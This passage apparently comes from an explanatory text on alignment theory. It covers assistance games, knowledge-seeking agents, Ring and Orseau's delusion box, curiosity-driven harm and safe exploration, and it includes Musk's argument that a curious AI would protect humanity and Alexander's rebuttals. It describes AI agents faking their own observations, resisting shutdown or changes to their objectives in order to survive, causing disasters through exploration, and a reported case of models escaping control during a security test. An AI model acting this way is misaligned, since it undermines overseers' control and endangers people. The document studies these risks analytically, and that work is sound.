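Starting from $b=0.25$, the belief rises only to 0.4, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top instead would not help, because that move fits only the wrong shape. If the robot starts with a belief of more than two thirds in the wrong shape, no move by the person can stop it.

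The improved robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to communicate. Someone who wanted the other shape would place a block on top to make this clear, so the robot infers the wanted shape from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in games where every goal has its own distinguishing action, this reasoning identifies the goal in one step, whatever the robot initially believed. The designer still has to list the possible shapes. If the person wants a shape that isn't on the list, the robot will treat every move as evidence for one that is.

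*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) tries to relax this requirement. It argues that existing assistance games cannot represent the open-ended, changing preferences of people who talk to a language model. Its agent infers goals from conversation, which can include constraints and other instructions that are not written as reward functions. A person can then add a goal that the designer never thought of, but has to put it into words.

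*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which a human and an assistant have to work out a shared code. In each round, only the human sees the current preference. The assistant sees the human's action, responds, and then sees the reward that they both receive. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for such games. Over time, the pair earns on average at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

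The remaining shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions correspond to assistant policies, halving it takes only about four times as many. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved fundamental limits on learning when preferences can change in response to the assistant's actions.

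Their assistant never sees the preference itself, but after every round it receives a score for how well things went, which someone or something has to produce. The assistants of Emmons and colleagues and of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do not need to see a score, but they need a reward function for every value of $\theta$ and a model of how a person with each $\theta$ behaves. A designer has to write both or learn them from data. *AssistanceZero*, for instance, learns its human model by imitation. The supervisor no longer has to pick one reward in advance, but still has to be available to act, answer or score the results.

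## Would an agent that wants only information be safe?

An agent that wants only information has no reason to avoid breaking things or hurting people when it can learn from doing so. Some people see giving an agent no reward as a route to safe AI, because the supervisor can't choose the wrong reward and the agent has no reward signal to tamper with.

### An agent without a teacher

The theoretical case begins with AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. It considers every world that a computer program could produce and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau (2014, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*) points out that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it still needs some "teacher" to define its rewards. Orseau (2011, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*) had already proposed an agent that learns as AIXI does but aims only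 to explore its world as well as possible.

Each candidate world is a program $q$ that turns the agent's actions into observations. A program $|q|$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-|q|}$, so simpler worlds count for more. The agent discards a program when an observation contradicts it. After a history $h$, the remaining weight is

$$\rho(h)=\sum_{q\text{ consistent with }h}2^{-|q|},$$

and the agent acts to make this as small as it can by some future time.

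Suppose three worlds remain possible, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first button turns on a light only in the first world, while the second turns it on in the first two. Pressing the first button leaves worlds with a total weight of 0.5, whether or not the light turns on. Pressing the second leaves a total weight of 0.75 with probability 0.75 and 0.25 otherwise, an average of 0.625. The agent presses the first button because it leaves less weight on average.

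This works only in deterministic worlds. In a random world, the 2011 agent can mistake noise for information, like the curious agents that watch a noisy television. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) instead rewards the agent for the information it expects to gain about which world it is in. This is the parameter information defined earlier, with every computable set of rules as a candidate. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this objective coincides with the 2011 agent's when all the candidate worlds are deterministic.

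Orseau proved that the 2011 agent is asymptotically optimal for a class of planning horizons, meaning that its choices eventually become as good for gaining knowledge as those of an agent that knew the true world from the start. The 2013 agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. A reward maximiser does not need to do this, and may never learn what would have followed from an option that looked bad.

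### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked in 2011 what agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also chooses a program $d_t$ for the box. If the world produces the observation $o_t^e$, the agent sees

$$o_t=d_t(o_t^e).$$

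A reward maximiser programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it would otherwise earn an average reward of $\bar r$, it will do this once its probability that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, and possibly sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 67%. A goal-seeking agent fakes the observations that signal success, and an agent that wants to predict correctly replaces its observations with predictable ones.

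The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because it wrote the program and already knows its output. In the example with the buttons, a box that always shows the light on would not rule out any of the three worlds. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment".

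Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not fully prove them, and they claim only that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. The argument also depends on what information the agent seeks. The tiger agent that keeps opening doors already knows the rules, but it can create new uncertainty about the tiger's position at any time. A practical agent can also exploit errors in its estimate of information gain, which the idealised agent computes exactly.

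Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. With a delusion box available, the reward maximiser behaves like an agent that only wants to survive, because it can give itself maximum reward as long as its code stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent still has to explore its environment, but it also tries to survive, since a damaged agent may be unable to learn more. It would therefore have a reason to resist a supervisor who wanted to switch it off or change its objective.

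### Musk's claim about interesting people

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has argued that a curious AI would protect people. In July 2023 he said that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

Musk explained the idea at more length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because that is more interesting than "a bunch of rocks". He argued that eliminating people would free up only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose the information associated with humanity. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties.

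In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), Musk named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important things for AI safety and said that an AI with both would "foster humanity". He gave the latest version of this argument in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired on 20 October 2026. According to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that a curious system would find a humanity living on many planets far more worth studying than a dead universe. He does not expect people to remain in control, and compares their future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which humans mostly leave alone.

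### Learning by breaking things

Part of Musk's argument is sound. An agent can't study something it has destroyed, so curiosity gives it a reason to preserve things it can still learn from.

Suppose a robot wants to know how much weight a glass can bear. The glass will break at a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 8, each equally likely. A label on the glass shows whether this number is from 1 to 4 or from 5 to 8.

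| Test | Information gain (bits) | Probability that the glass breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Read the label | 1.00 | 0 |
| Load 1 kg | 0.54 | 12.5% |
| Load 4 kg | 1.00 | 50% |
| Add 1 kg at a time until it breaks | 3.00 | 100% |

If the robot has time for only one test, it breaks the glass. If it could also learn something from the intact glass, such as how it rings when struck, it would test that first and break the glass afterwards. The robot leaves the glass whole only while it expects to learn more that way, so over a long enough run, curiosity may only delay the damage.

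Curiosity also gives an agent a use for almost any resource. Suppose it measures a quantity with $n$ identical instruments, and its initial belief and each instrument's error both have a variance of 1. Together, the readings provide $\tfrac12\ln(1+n)$ nats, which is 0.35 for one instrument, 2.3 for a hundred and 4.6 for ten thousand. Each new instrument adds less information than the last, but always some, so an agent that wants only information has no reason to stop building them unless it could learn more by using the materials in another way.

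### Does "interesting" mean "treated well"?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. He argued that a curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and might keep half of humanity in misery as a control group.

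The control group follows from ordinary statistics. Suppose an agent wants to know how much a famine shortens lives and can decide how many of 1,000 people go hungry. It starts with no idea how long well-fed people live. We can measure lifespans in units that give the variation between people a variance of 1, and suppose that the agent's belief about the effect of famine also has a variance of 1. If $n_1$ people starve and $n_0$ are fed, the experiment provides

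$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{n_0n_1}{n_0+n_1}\right)$$

bits of information about the effect.

| People starved | People fed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 990 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 500 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has a good reason to feed 500 people and an equally good reason to starve the other 500.

The agent might also need far fewer people than there are. Suppose it is trying to learn what share of people have some trait, and at first treats every share as equally likely. A random sample of a million people provides about 9.4 bits of information, and the remaining eight billion or so would add only about 6.5 more. Musk could answer that each person's life is unique, so the agent has separate questions about each one. Alexander doubts that it would need living people to answer them, since it could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles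 and simulate the rest.

Patel also objected in the interview that even if people are more interesting than rocks, they may be less interesting than what an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would add little, but Patel pointed out that the AI could build a million different kinds. He also observed that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. But humans have many motives besides curiosity, including sympathy for animals, so the protected zones do not show what curiosity alone would lead to.

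Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to train an AI to have exactly the curiosity its designer intends. An AI rewarded for behaviour that seems curious might learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. It would explore diligently during training, but once it was powerful enough, it could get that knowledge by emptying the solar system, so that there was nothing left to be unsure about. This objection is weaker against agents that calculate information gain from a formula, because the designer at least knows what they are maximising. The arguments about broken glasses and control groups still apply fully to those agents.

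Alexander also notes that the choice is hard to reverse. A person can order an obedient AI to be curious and later order it to stop, but an AI built only to be curious has no reason to obey.

### Exploring until disaster

An agent may also do harm by accident, because it can't always know which experiments are dangerous before it tries them. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that some agents with very strong learning guarantees will eventually cause every disaster that stays within their reach.

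Their agents do receive rewards, between 0 and 1 at each step, in a single endless run with no resets. The value $V^\pi$ of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, and $V^*$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

$$V^*(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)\to 0$$

with probability 1 in every computable world, where $h_t$ is its history up to step $t$. This asks only that the agent eventually does as well as it still can. An agent at the bottom of a pit meets the standard if no policy could get it out.

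The theorem also makes a "No Heaven" assumption that the agent's value in the true world never approaches 1, so the agent is never close to receiving perfect rewards forever.

The central step is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose it presses a red button 100 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some computable world matches the real one exactly, except that the 101st press brings perfect rewards forever. The agent would have the same experiences in both worlds, so it would also stop pressing in that world, miss the perfect rewards, and fail the guarantee. An agent that meets the guarantee must therefore keep pressing the button forever, however rarely. The same reasoning applies to any finite sequence of actions that a program could specify.

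If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing some event, the probability that the event hasn't happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. So, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some minimum probability.

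Cohen and colleagues apply their theorem to the agent's own destruction. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, since an agent acting freely in the real world normally can. But the theorem covers any event, including one that harms only other people. They also proved a slightly weaker result for agents whose shortfall approaches zero only on average.

The theorem covers at least one agent driven partly by curiosity. Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), pursues reward but is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. The theorem assumes a guarantee about rewards, so it does not cover an agent that wants only information. Orseau and colleagues show that their 2013 agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have nothing left to learn. This protects the agent from traps it can foresee,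 but not the glass, because breaking the glass does not trap the agent.

The theorem also doesn't specify how soon the disaster will come, and a robot that runs for a year need not try everything. Nor does the conclusion apply to an agent without the guarantee. AIXI may be such an agent, since it can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. Another earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though that step may never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.50 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so it sticks with the safe action. If the uncertain action then starts to earn 1 at step 200, the agent will never find out.

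As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out.

### Limits on exploration

A designer can limit exploration with a constraint. If $c_t$ measures the harm done at step $t$, the agent maximises its information gain while keeping the expected total harm within a budget:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t IG_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

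Let a broken glass count as a harm of 1. With a budget of zero, the robot reads the label, gains 1 bit and leaves the glass alone. With a budget of 0.125, it can also test the glass with 1 kg whenever the label says "lower half", which raises its expected gain to 1.41 bits. The supervisor has to specify that broken glass is harmful and decide how much risk is acceptable. The harm $c_t$ is an extrinsic reward with the sign reversed.

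Some of the methods that Cohen and colleagues survey seem to avoid this choice. One allows only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state. This would protect the glass without a specific rule about it, but the designer must still decide which differences between states matter and how likely a return has to be. Under a careless definition, a robot could lock someone in a room for an hour, because unlocking the door afterwards would count as returning to the earlier state.

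Pessimistic agents judge each action by the worst outcome consistent with their evidence. An example from control theory is the 2026 minimax controller described earlier, which plans against worst-case disturbances. Suppose an untested route earns 1 in one plausible world and −100 in another, while the usual route earns 0.5 in both. A pessimist takes the usual route, but an agent that wants only information and considers the two worlds equally likely takes the untested one, because the result reveals which world it is in, a full bit of information.

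Pessimism won't make that second agent careful unless someone also tells it which outcomes are bad. If its only aim is information, the worst outcome for it is learning nothing, so it would avoid uninformative experiments and still break the glass.

Letting an agent explore in simulation, as developers of self-driving cars do, protects people from its mistakes as long as it can't affect anything outside the simulation. That condition is hard to meet with capable systems. *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (The News International, July 2026) reported that some of OpenAI's most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test. The report does not link this to curiosity, but it shows that a test environment may fail to contain the models being tested.

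Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. Their agent, Mentee, maintains beliefs about the world and the mentor's policy. It usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it lets the mentor act and learns from the result. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control.

In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple test world where some mistakes were permanent, it did better than both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee assumes that the true world and the mentor's real policy are among the candidates Mentee considers. It also covers only reward, so Mentee could still cause harm by acting on mistaken beliefs.

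A supervisor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than Mentee if the supervisor can reliably recognise danger in time, but they doubt that a supervisor always can. A person may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because they never think of it, and might not recognise it when an agent starts to carry it out.

By choosing the mentor, the supervisor also shows the agent what behaviour they consider acceptable. Cohen and colleagues recommend a pilot as the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery. A robot that learned about drinking glasses from a waiter would see very different experiments from one that learned from a product tester.
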